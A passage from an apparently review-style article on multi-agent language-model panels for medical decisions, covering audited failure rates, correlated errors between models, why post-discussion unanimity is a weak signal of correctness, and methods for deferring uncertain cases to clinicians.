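| Synthesis | Contradiction neglect | Agents give one answer for incompatible reasons, and the chair treats them as agreeing | 5.48% | 17 |
| Synthesis | Self-contradiction | The chair reverses its conclusion between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 16 |

**Reading.** Unsupported findings occur mostly on image questions. The auditor flagged them in 3.5% of MedQA cases, which are text-only, and 36.1% of VQA-RAD cases, which include images. The rate also depends heavily on the model. On image questions, it was 15% for GPT-5.2 and 58% for Qwen-3VL, a much smaller model. Agents ignored input less often. In one PathVQA case, the question was about a marked element in a diagram of amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit. The agent gave a textbook fact about amyloid and never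 mentioned the marked element.

The 22.71% figure for wrong specialties covers only designs that choose their specialists case by case. More than half of the mismatches (373 of 652) came from PathVQA, where the roles didn't suit the case 79% of the time. For a microscope slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

The overall rate of missing specialist reasoning, 42.73%, is raised by one design, HealthcareAgent, whose reviewers are safety checkers and not medical specialists. Its rate was 91%, while the rate across the other five designs was 31%. The failure is easy to recognise. For example, when asked whether a tumour was bloody, an internal medicine agent described the specimen only as "reddish" and "moist".

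The figure for repetition is the most striking and needs the most careful reading. A case is flagged if even one agent repeats itself at one step, and most cases include several reviews. The rate for individual contributions is 86.89%. Repetition is also harmless when the question was easy and the first answer right, since there may be nothing to add. Still, the figure shows that approval from a second or third agent is rarely an additional check.

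One PubMedQA case shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. The question was whether ultrasound helps doctors insert a line into the jugular vein. In the study behind it, ultrasound made no difference for 188 patients and helped the other 52, so the right answer was "maybe". All three agents focused on the smaller group and answered "yes". When asked to review the report, the radiology agent repeated the point and added general remarks about good practice.

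Review can also correct an answer by producing a new argument from the evidence. Another question was whether working in a helicopter makes it harder to place a breathing tube. A ReConcile agent first answered no, because the success rates didn't differ significantly. After review, it switched to the right answer, on the grounds that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus. Its revised reasoning also considered the speed of the procedure.

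**Synthesis.** Authority bias includes deference to several specialists who agree, as well as to one senior role. In a MedXpertQA case, a baby was well at birth and became ill after starting baby foods. Agents for paediatrics, genetics and neonatology all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar in milk. The chair accepted this because all three specialists agreed. But a baby with galactosaemia would have become ill on milk, long before weaning. The right answer was the enzyme defect behind hereditary fructose intolerance, which appears when a child first eats foods containing fructose.

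In two further cases, the chair relied on job titles or vote counts when it should have gone back to the image. In the first, two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic CT scan, but the chair followed the radiology agent instead, and the auditor flagged authority bias. In the second, the radiology agent saw enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The chair acknowledged that imaging expertise mattered but sided with the majority and got the answer wrong, and the auditor flagged a suppressed minority. Deferring to the radiologist about a scan makes sense among human doctors because the radiologist has years of training that the others lack, but in these panels the same model plays all three specialists, so the radiology agent has no extra training.

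As published, MedAgents gives its chair only the agents' analyses, not the case itself, which may help explain why it had the highest rate of authority bias, 49%.

### What the failures cost

A high rate of failures does not necessarily mean a high rate of wrong answers. Of the five designs audited for authority bias, HealthcareAgent had the lowest rate, 11%, but also the lowest accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report how often each failure occurs, but not how much it raises the chance of a wrong answer.

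The published figures give a rough upper limit on how many errors came from suppressing a correct minority. Four designs (ColaCare, MAC, HealthcareAgent and MedAgents) convened several agents for every case and had one agent make the final decision. Together they gave 2,585 wrong answers, and the auditor flagged a suppressed correct minority in 481 cases. Even if all 481 ended in a wrong answer, they would account for less than a fifth of the errors. In the rest, the auditor found no correct minority for the chair to overrule, most likely because no agent still held the right answer by then. Better protection for dissent would therefore not have prevented most of these errors.

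### Two unanimous wrong answers

In the first case, the question was whether a photograph of a post-mortem specimen showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, the dense bone around the inner ear. A MAC panel running on Qwen-3VL started well, and the agent under audit chose the right option. But the agent mistook the specimen's white rectangular label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation.

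No other agent corrected the description. Later contributions built on the idea that an operation was in progress, and the panel ended up unanimously supporting the wrong option. To a clinician who saw only the votes, this would look like a successful consultation in which one agent reconsidered and everyone came to agree. Looking at the photograph would have revealed the mistake. An audit also has to start before the vote, because the error in this case was in the description that came with a correct first answer.

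The second case is about cancer of the oesophagus. The question was which group of lymph nodes counts as distant from the tumour and not regional. The distinction matters because cancer in distant nodes usually means a more advanced stage and different treatment. Three MedAgents specialists running on Qwen-3 all chose option E, for reasons that don't fit together:

- The internal medicine agent stated that node groups 1 to 20 are all regional, but also that some systems treat group 1 as distant.
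- The radiology agent placed group 1 outside the regional nodes.
- The surgery agent added that group 20, the nodes around the coeliac artery, is distant too.

The chair wrote that all three specialists agreed and put the differences down to terminology. The right answer was option G.

The votes in this case were unanimous from the start, so the chair had no dissent to suppress. But the chair left out that the specialists were using different staging rules, which would have warned a clinician that the panel didn't know the right one. A summary that listed the three reasons side by side would have kept that information. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis to check.

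### How far to trust the rates

The auditor is itself a language model, and it makes mistakes. The clinical experts rejected 48 of the 200 alarms they reviewed and found failures in 6 of the 200 steps that the auditor had cleared. About 76% of its alarms were therefore right, and about 3% of its clearances were wrong. If the auditor flags a share *f* of cases, this suggests

true rate ≈ 0.76*f* + 0.03(1 − *f*)

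For authority bias, *f* is 0.288, and the formula gives 0.219 + 0.021, or about 24% instead of 29%. For suppressed minorities, *f* is 0.051, and the formula gives 0.039 + 0.028, or about 7% instead of 5%. The correction lowers the first estimate and raises the second because false alarms matter most when a failure is common, while a few misses among the many cleared cases can outweigh them when it is rare.

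The formula is rough because it pools ten types of failure, and the auditor's accuracy varies widely between them. The experts upheld 19 of 20 alarms about wrong specialties but only 12 of 20 about missing specialist reasoning. They upheld 13 of 20 alarms about authority bias and found no missed cases, which would put the true rate near 19%. They upheld 14 of 20 about suppressed minority opinions and again found no missed cases, which would put the true rate near 3.6%, about half the pooled estimate.

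A sample of twenty cleared steps is too small to rule out a much higher rate, though. If the auditor had missed a failure in 14% of the steps it cleared, a sample of twenty would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no misses. The true rate of suppressed minorities would then be about 17%. The plausible range is therefore roughly 4% to 17%, and the 5.11% in the abstract is more precise than the evidence supports.

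The same arithmetic affects the auditor's reported sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches. Zhu and colleagues put it at 96.5%, but they measured it on a sample split evenly between alarms and clearances. When checking for suppressed minorities, the auditor cleared about 95% of cases. If the pooled error rates apply to those cases, it would catch only about 58% of the minorities that were really suppressed, so a hospital shouldn't expect a similar tool to find nearly all of them.

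The experts judged single steps, whereas the headline rates count whole cases. A case with two alarms is more likely to contain a real failure than a case with one, and in a case with six cleared steps, the auditor had six chances to miss a failure. If the auditor's mistakes are independent, both effects make the true rate per case higher than the formula gives.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement was only moderate, with a three-judge kappa of 0.48 for authority bias, 0.50 for suppressed minorities and 0.41 for contradiction neglect. Part of the uncertainty is therefore about what should count as a failure, and a better auditor would not remove it.

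Finally, Gemini-3-Flash was both the auditor and one of the models under audit. An auditor that reads images the same way as the panel could miss the errors they share. Panels running on Gemini-3-Flash had the fewest flagged findings on images, at 8%, but they may also read images better. The auditor was not lenient with them in general. On image questions, it flagged authority bias in 34% of their cases, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2.

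### Whether discussion makes panels worse

The auditor flagged authority bias in 35% of 4,802 first syntheses, 63% of 310 second ones and 69% of 96 third ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a bias that strengthens as the rounds go on. But the panels start another round only if the agents haven't yet agreed, so the later rounds contain the contested cases. The rates could rise because discussion degrades the chair's judgment or because only hard cases get that far.

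The selection of hard cases for a second synthesis could explain the whole rise in authority bias. If discussion made no difference, and the 310 cases with a second synthesis already had a 63% rate of authority bias at the first, they would account for 196 of the 1,695 alarms at that stage. The remaining 1,499 alarms would be spread over the other 4,492 cases, a plausible rate of 33%. Selection could also explain the whole rise in suppressed minorities, from 3.75% at the first synthesis to 17.42% at the second.

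The auditor flagged contradiction neglect, by contrast, in 163 of the 4,802 first syntheses (3.39%) and in 165 of the 310 second ones (53.23%). Even if all 163 of the first flags were in cases that went on to a second round, they would not account for all 165 later ones, so something must have changed within those cases.

It isn't clear what changed. The chair may have become less careful once it had a previous report to defend. Or the reviewers' objections may have added contradictions to the transcript, giving the chair more to overlook and the auditor more to find. Running every case for three rounds, whether or not the agents agree, would help separate these explanations. Experiments on conformity, discussed below, test more directly whether agents give way to each other.

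### From exam questions to patients

Every case in the audit is a multiple-choice question with one accepted answer, and the relevant facts are given in a paragraph, an abstract or a single image. A real patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, new test results keep coming in, and the treatment plan has to account for the patient's wishes. An old allergy letter is easier to miss in such a record than in an exam question, so the rates for text questions could understate those in clinical use. They could also overstate the rates for products that combine agents with fixed rules or a literature search, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

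The results also depend on the model. On text questions, the auditor flagged authority bias in about 3% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 34% for Qwen-3, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers. With differences this large, an average across models doesn't describe any one of them, and newer models may do better than any in the study. Repetition, however, was above 94% for every model. The sample is also smaller than the total of 14,400 cases suggests, because those cases are 600 questions asked 24 times each.

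*When Teamwork Fails*, a 2026 study, examines how well established panel designs predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, and describes their efficacy as notably limited. Predicting death is a different task from advising on treatment, however. No clinician took part in the consultations that Zhu and colleagues audited, so the audit's rates don't show how often a doctor would have noticed a false consensus in time, or how often a patient would have been harmed.

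## Agreement as a sign of certainty

A clinician will probably trust a recommendation more after reading that every agent on the panel agreed. How reasonable that is depends mostly on whether the agents' mistakes are independent.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, such as whether a drug is safe for a patient, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. They agree in 52% of cases and are right in 51.2 / 52 = 98.5% of those, so unanimity would then be a good reason for confidence.

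If two of the agents always copy the third, the panel is unanimous every time and right 80% of the time, so its agreement adds nothing to one agent's answer. If they copy in a random half of cases and answer independently in the rest, all three are right in 65.6% of cases and all three are wrong in 10.4%. A unanimous answer is then right about 86% of the time.

| How the agents answer | Cases with unanimity | Unanimous answers that are right | Unanimous and wrong, per 1,000 cases |
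|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 98.5% | 8 |
| Copying half the time | 76% | 86% | 104 |
| Always copying | 100% | 80% | 200 |

Agreement becomes less informative as it becomes more common. A panel may agree on nearly every patient because its agents are excellent or because they copy each other, and a buyer can't tell which from the rate of agreement alone.

"Copying" here means anything that makes mistakes coincide, including habits the agents learned in training. In this simple model, the share of cases with copying equals the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. A measured correlation can therefore be used as that share in the calculation.

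### Why models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can also all choose the same plausible wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

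Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, and a standard formula turns that into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation:

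effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three models would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent models of the same accuracy. In the three-agent example, a correlation of 0.39 would lower the accuracy of unanimous answers from 98.5% to about 88%.

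Another study, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the higher-than-predicted rate matters for panels. Two models can look reasonably independent on most questions even when there are a few that every available model gets wrong, and voting cannot correct those failures.

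The closest measurement in medicine is by Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 200 written radiology questions to 34 models that a hospital could run itself. When they grouped the models in threes, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. This rose slightly, to 6.5%, when the models also received retrieved reference material. The rise may be because shared sources can align models' conclusions, as *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* suggests. On each of the 15 riskiest questions, 18 to 33 of the 34 models chose an option that a radiologist had marked as likely to cause meaningful harm.

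*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models in forecasting events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Agreement within an AI panel that imitates a team meeting therefore deserves less trust from clinicians than agreement among several colleagues who reached the same conclusion separately.

Mixing companies' models helps with this, but perhaps not much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, if they accept false claims at rates *p* and *q* and their errors have correlation *r*:

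both wrong = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% when the correlation is 0.36. Using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The actual rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often each model errs mattered more than which family it came from. Mixed chains did better in NOHARM, but that may be more because they had strong reviewers than because their models erred independently.

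### Deferral, coverage and AUROC

Agreement could help a panel decide which cases it should not answer, even if it doesn't prove an answer right. Deferral means passing a case to a clinician because the system's answer is too uncertain. In decision support a clinician sees every case anyway, so deferral is a warning to work the case up without relying on the panel. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. If it defers 200 of 1,000 cases, its coverage is 80%, and the deferral has worked if the error rate among the other 800 is clearly lower than among all 1,000.

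AUROC measures how well a signal of certainty separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the percent chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower certainty rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and a score of 100 means every wrong answer has a lower rating than every right one.

### Votes before and after a consultation

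Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested how discussion affects agreement. They simplified MedAgents to nine model calls. The first call names three specialist roles. Three agents then analyse the question separately and cast initial votes, and a coordinator condenses their analyses into a report of three to five sentences. Each agent reads the question, the report and the opening of its own analysis, then casts a final vote. The ninth call uses the three final positions to pick the answer. Unlike the voters in the original MedAgents, these agents see the question again when they vote and can change their answers.

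The researchers ran the protocol on three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,272 questions from MedQA and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese collection. The table gives the MedQA results before and after consultation.

| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with unanimity | 81.2% → 96.8% | 90.3% → 96.1% | 55.8% → 83.7% |
| Unanimous answers that were right | 89.9% → 84.5% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 79.9% → 70.9% |
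| Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | 8.2% → 15.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% | 11.2% → 24.3% |
| AUROC of agreement | 69.2 → 54.3 | 67.8 → 57.3 | 66.9 → 57.2 |
| Accuracy of the consultation | 83.3% | 90.7% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy of self-consistency | 86.3% | 91.7% | 71.5% |

The pattern was the same for the Vietnamese questions. Across all six combinations of model and question set, the AUROC of agreement fell from 62–69 to 54–57, close to chance.

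Self-consistency, with five calls, was more accurate than the nine-call consultation for every model on MedQA, although the difference for Llama-3.3-70B could be due to chance. The two methods were about equal on the Vietnamese questions. On MedQA, the majority of the initial votes was within a point of the final answer's accuracy, so the discussion added almost nothing to accuracy.

Translated into cases, Qwen3-32B's results look like this for every 1,000 MedQA questions:

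| | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 730 | 818 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 82 | 150 |
| Split, but the answer was right | 111 | 15 |
| Split, and the answer was wrong | 77 | 17 |

The bottom row is approximate for the votes after consultation, because the ninth call occasionally overrides them. The total number of wrong answers rose only slightly, from 159 to 167, but the share with a split vote fell from nearly half before consultation to about one in ten afterwards. A clinician who trusted every unanimous answer would have accepted 82 wrong answers before consultation and 150 after it.

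These counts also explain the AUROC. Before consultation, the vote was split for 48% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones. Because this signal has only two levels, its AUROC is 50 plus half the difference between those shares, or 67.6. After consultation, the shares were 10% and 2%, which gives 54.2.

Deferral therefore works less well when it relies on the final votes. Suppose the system passes the 200 least certain of 1,000 cases to a clinician and answers the other 800. If it ranks the cases by the initial votes, about 82 of its answers are wrong. If it ranks them by the final votes, about 124 are wrong, compared with about 134 if it chooses the 200 at random.

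### Giving way, right or wrong

The useful disagreements were mostly two against one. In those cases, a lone Qwen3-32B agent switched to the majority answer on MedQA 76% of the time when it was wrong and 72% of the time when it was right. Across all the models and both question sets, the rates were 63% to 78% for wrong dissenters and 59% to 72% for right ones. When exactly one agent started with the correct answer, the final answer was wrong 65% to 78% of the time.

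Some convergence is inevitable, and if agents agree on everything, their agreement can't rank anything. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation to find out whether convergence alone was to blame. They kept all the recorded initial votes and regenerated only the final votes on questions that had split two to one, 200 times under each of three rules:

- When dissenters switched at the rates seen in the experiment, Qwen3-32B's simulated AUROC on MedQA was 55.4, close to the real 54.3.
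- When all dissenters switched at a single rate, whether right or wrong, it was 55.0.
- When only wrong dissenters switched, it was 66.1, although the panel became unanimous almost as often.

Out of every 100 split questions for Qwen3-32B, the majority was right on about 60, the dissenter on about 28, and nobody on 12. If three-quarters of dissenters give way regardless of who is right, the panel becomes unanimous on 75 questions and is right on about 45 of those, or 60%. If only the wrong dissenters give way, it becomes unanimous on 72 and is right on 60 of those, or 83%. The two panels become unanimous about equally often, but a clinician could learn much from the new unanimity only in the second case.

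In the experiment, panels reached a final vote of three to nil in two ways. When the agents had agreed from the start, their final answer was correct 81% to 94% of the time on MedQA, compared with 58% to 63% when they had started split two to one.

Neither using different models nor removing the chair's summary solved the problem in two variations on the Vietnamese questions. In the first, three different models replaced the three copies. They were initially unanimous less often than the copies, but more reliable when they were. Over the consultation, unanimity rose from 40% to 79% of questions, while the accuracy of unanimous answers fell from 86% to 74% and the AUROC fell from 68 to 57. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model, whose own accuracy improved a good deal, but the panel was less accurate than self-consistency with Qwen3-32B alone. In the second variation, the agents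 read each other's full analyses instead of a report, and the AUROC still fell from 63 to 55.

### Exam questions, short messages and stronger models

The experiment used four-option questions that did not involve real patients, and no clinician reviewed them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found that average accuracy across 14 models dropped from 82.3% to 50.9% when they removed the answer options. Without options, agents can be wrong in more ways, so their agreement might be stronger evidence that they are right. But they could also all overlook the same diagnosis because nothing prompts them to consider it. In Chen's study, all the models failed the same 12.7% of a set of graduate science questions when they had to answer without options, which suggests that multiple choice hides some shared failures.

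Agents shared at most 500 characters from each analysis and had only one round of discussion. The short messages are unlikely to explain the result, given the variation in which agents shared full analyses. The limit of one round remains a fair objection, because a second or third round might bring out a decisive argument or just give the majority more time to prevail.

The models are also modest by current standards, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compressed them and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. The best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested score 94.7% on MedQA. A panel of such models would be right more often when unanimous because it would be right more often overall. That would not show whether its level of agreement could still help identify the remaining errors, and Nguyen and colleagues leave proprietary and reasoning models to future work.

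The limited evidence on stronger models isn't reassuring. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) held four-round debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) and Qwen3-32B. Of 1,963 questions on which the three models disagreed at first, 469 (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Among health questions, 46 of 145 (31.7%) did.

A stronger model can also be more consistent without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered hard science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, more often than smaller models in the same family, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. A smaller, exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the strongest. GPT-4.1 is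 well behind today's best models, and these questions are harder than most clinical ones. Even so, a hospital that upgrades its panel should measure again how often the panel's unanimous answers are wrong.

### Signals that work better than final votes

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how well other signals identified the panel's wrong final answers. The ranges below are for MedQA.

| Signal | Model calls | AUROC |
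|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five independent answers | 5 | 70–77 |
| Agreement among the initial votes | 4 | 67–69 |
| Agreement among three complete consultations | 27 | 66–70 |
| Whether two different models give the same quick answer | 2 | 63–70 |
| Whether any agent changed its vote | 9 | 64–67 |
| Agreement among the final votes | 9 | 54–57 |
| Complexity grade, as in MDAgents | 1 | 48–53 |

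Signals from separate reasoning performed best. Agreement among the five independent answers used in self-consistency was the strongest, although part of its lead may come from a setting that made the answers more varied. The initial votes were almost as good, and a developer only has to save them because a panel already produces them. Repeating the whole consultation took far more computation for no consistent gain. Rerunning it under different chairs, discussed below, is another way to look for instability. The complexity grade was useless for predicting errors with these models, which is a problem for a design that uses it to decide whether a patient gets a panel.

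A changed vote is easy to show a clinician, and it was nearly as informative as the initial votes, because a panel whose agents changed their votes probably started out divided.

Nguyen and colleagues also used disagreement to decide when to consult. A system that stopped whenever the three initial votes matched came within 0.4 points of the full protocol's accuracy, and averaged 4.5 to 7 calls instead of nine. Another version consulted only when fewer than four of five independent answers agreed. On MedQA, it did better than always consulting but no better than self-consistency, so even well-targeted discussion was hard to justify there.

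None of these signals is strong. An AUROC of 77 means that when a right answer and a wrong answer are paired at random, the wrong one looks more certain nearly a quarter of the time (counting ties as half). Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. It averaged 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 87.8 for dangerous mistakes, a gap too small for a clinician to rely on.

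A model's stated confidence is easy to obtain, and ReConcile weights its votes by it, but it tends to be high whatever the answer. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, its correlation with accuracy never exceeded 0.124, and one model, Grok, rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers. In the study of voting history described next, stated confidence had an AUROC of 58.5 on MedQA, compared with 67.7 for agreement among the first round of answers.

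**Voting history.** *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) presents ProbeGuard, a system that uses the log of how agreement formed to decide when to decline to answer. It runs on top of a medical system that samples eight answers and stops if they all agree. If they differ, the medical system searches the literature and tries again, for up to eight rounds. This stopping rule partly explains why final agreement had an AUROC of 51.2, close to chance. A score based on the whole log, including how long minority answers lasted and how often the leading answer changed, reached 69.6. The first round of votes alone reached 67.7, so the rest of the history added very little.

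ProbeGuard's more original idea is to challenge the model's answer even when all eight answers agree from the start and the vote therefore gives no warning of error. On MedQA, 100 of 746 such unanimous answers were wrong, as were 79% on the expert-level MedXpertQA. ProbeGuard searches for evidence against the unanimous answer, shows it to the model and asks again. Across three sets of questions, this overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. At those rates, it would overturn 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong MedQA answers and 21 to 36 of the 646 right ones. An answer that remains unchanged is therefore slightly more likely to be right, although the challenge leaves most wrong answers in place.

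The system combines this test with a check on whether the eight explanations support one another. It then uses questions with known answers to set a threshold that should keep the error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9% of those wrong. Had it answered all of them, it would have got 13.4% wrong. A 15% limit is still far too loose for choosing a patient's drugs, and the results cover only small models and multiple-choice questions.

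With **conformal prediction sets**, a system can give every option that remains plausible instead of one answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues ask each debating agent for a probability for every option and average the results. They then use questions with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the options above it include the right one in about 95% of cases. The system can act if only one option remains, but a person decides if there are several. If the set for the woman with the bladder infection contained both cefalexin and fosfomycin, her doctor would at least know that the choice was open.

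The sets contained more than one option for 81.9% of the debates that ended in a unanimous wrong answer, and for 31.9% of those that ended in a unanimous right one. On the health questions, the method flagged 59 of 67 unanimous wrong answers, but it also flagged 232 of 335 unanimous right ones. A clinician would have to review 291 cases to find 59 errors. That is about one error in every five flagged cases, compared with one in six among all the unanimous answers. The benefit is in the unflagged cases, where about 7% of the answers were wrong.

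A simple rule that acted only when the top option had a probability of at least 95% did about as well overall as the conformal method, flagging 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method also provides the list of alternatives and a guarantee about how often that list includes the right answer. The guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set the cut-off, so the list may include the right answer less than 95% of the time for patients with failing kidneys, or at a hospital whose patients differ from the test questions.

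**Routing to a clinician.** HetMedAgent, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, has a rule for calling in a doctor. Its specialists are separately trained models that read different data, such as electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound, before a language model combines their findings. The software averages three numbers:

uncertainty = ⅓(1 − highest specialist confidence) + ⅓(average conflict between specialists) + ⅓(incoherence of the reasoning)

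If the uncertainty score passes a threshold, the case goes to a clinician, whose feedback can shift the threshold. The conflict term avoids the main problem with final votes because the specialists work separately. The other two terms are more doubtful. The confidence term uses only the most confident specialist, so a single overconfident one makes the case look safer. The incoherence term compares the wording of successive steps in the argument, and a wrong argument can be coherent. If the top confidence is 0.95, the conflict 0.3 and the incoherence 0.1, the uncertainty is only 0.15, even if the confident specialist has misread the scan.

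Routing cases to a doctor is worthwhile only if the doctor can catch what the system misses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that when a model failed to list the right diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases, which helps, but they missed it in most cases too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models may also have learned some mistakes from doctors' own writing, so a hospital has to give the same cases to its doctors and the model to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

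### Scores that report concordance

Some developers turn agreement into a number and present it alongside the recommendation. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Matrix Modeling for Medical Decision-Making*, Yan, Ni and colleagues describe a simulated cancer team of seven agents, including an oncologist, a radiologist, a nurse and a patient advocate. The system measures how closely the agents' rankings of the options agree using Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). On five sets of medical questions, *W* averaged 0.823, the agents reached consensus 89.3% of the time, and the answers were 87.5% accurate.

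*W* is a sound measure of concordance but not of certainty, because seven agents that copy one ranking score a perfect 1. If the agents all read a report that omitted the woman's allergy and gave the same ranking with cefalexin first, her doctor would see a score of 1 even though cefalexin was the most dangerous drug for her.

The averages don't show whether the score is useful either. If 89.3% of cases end in consensus and 12.5% of answers are wrong, the error rate when the agents agree could be anywhere from about 2%, if every disputed case was answered wrongly, to 14%, if all the wrong answers came from cases where the agents agreed. A developer who wants clinicians to read a concordance score as confidence should publish the error rate at each level of the score, and should calculate the score from rankings the agents made before reading each other's work.

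## Disagreement and how it is settled

Doctors may disagree about the facts of a patient's case, what the evidence means, or what matters most to the patient. They could disagree in any of these ways about the woman with the bladder infection.

- **Facts.** One agent writes that she has no drug allergies, and another reports anaphylaxis after a cephalosporin. Anyone who opens the old letter can see which is right.
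- **The meaning of evidence.** Both agents have the letter. One concludes that she must never take a cephalosporin again. The other argues that cefalexin might be safe if its chemical side chain differs from that of the drug she reacted to. Rereading the letter won't settle this, though an allergy specialist might.
- **What matters to the patient.** Suppose the infection spreads and she needs antibiotics through a drip. One agent advises admission, so that nurses can watch her kidneys and clotting. The other advises treatment at home, because she looks after her husband. They can agree on every fact and every risk and still disagree, and only she can say how much risk she would take to stay at home.

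When two agents disagree and a third takes a side, a panel that votes records two to one, whatever the disagreement is about. If the agents disagree about a fact that a letter would settle, reading the letter is better than voting. If they disagree about what the evidence means, the vote is some guide, provided their mistakes are fairly independent. The vote has no authority over whether the patient should go into hospital, because none of the agents is the patient.

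Some designs keep these disagreements visible. *Within the MDT Room* (2026) describes an interface for diagnosing rare diseases that shows each conflict between agents on a card. The clinician can highlight the disputed data and compare how each agent used it, which helps show whether the agents relied on different evidence or read the same evidence differently. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that the system should pass disputes about values to a person, and that doing so is not a failure of automation.

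Agents given different priorities may stop reflecting them once they deliberate. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of healthcare operations, not patient care, measured how clearly agents' scores reflected their assigned roles. All 12 measurements showed clear differences before the agents deliberated. After they exchanged arguments, only one still did, and three had reversed, although the role descriptions stayed the same. An agent assigned to represent the patient on a clinical panel could similarly shift towards the doctors' view.

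### Two cases in 230

*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that estimates the risk of stroke, coma or a similar complication in patients who have had surgery for a tear in the aorta. Agents for surgery, anaesthesia and neurology each give a probability, and a supervisor agent continues the discussion until all three probabilities are within 0.1 of each other or 17 rounds have passed. The supervisor then reports the average.

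The researchers tested four versions of the panel on 230 patients. A GPT-5 version that also received statistics on earlier patients ended without consensus in two cases. The other three, one using GPT-5 and two using DeepSeek-V3, reached consensus every time. In a later group of 120 patients, one DeepSeek version ended without consensus in one case.

Li and colleagues take the low rate as a sign of efficiency. A likelier explanation is that their test for consensus was easy to pass. One model played all the roles, and when the researchers gave GPT-5 the same patient five times, its highest and lowest estimates typically differed by only 4 to 5 percentage points. The panel's limit for agreement was about twice that, so the roles would have had to make the estimates differ much more before a disagreement was recorded. The limit is also loose for a complication that only 13% of these patients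 had, because estimates of 5% and 15%, a threefold difference, count as agreement.

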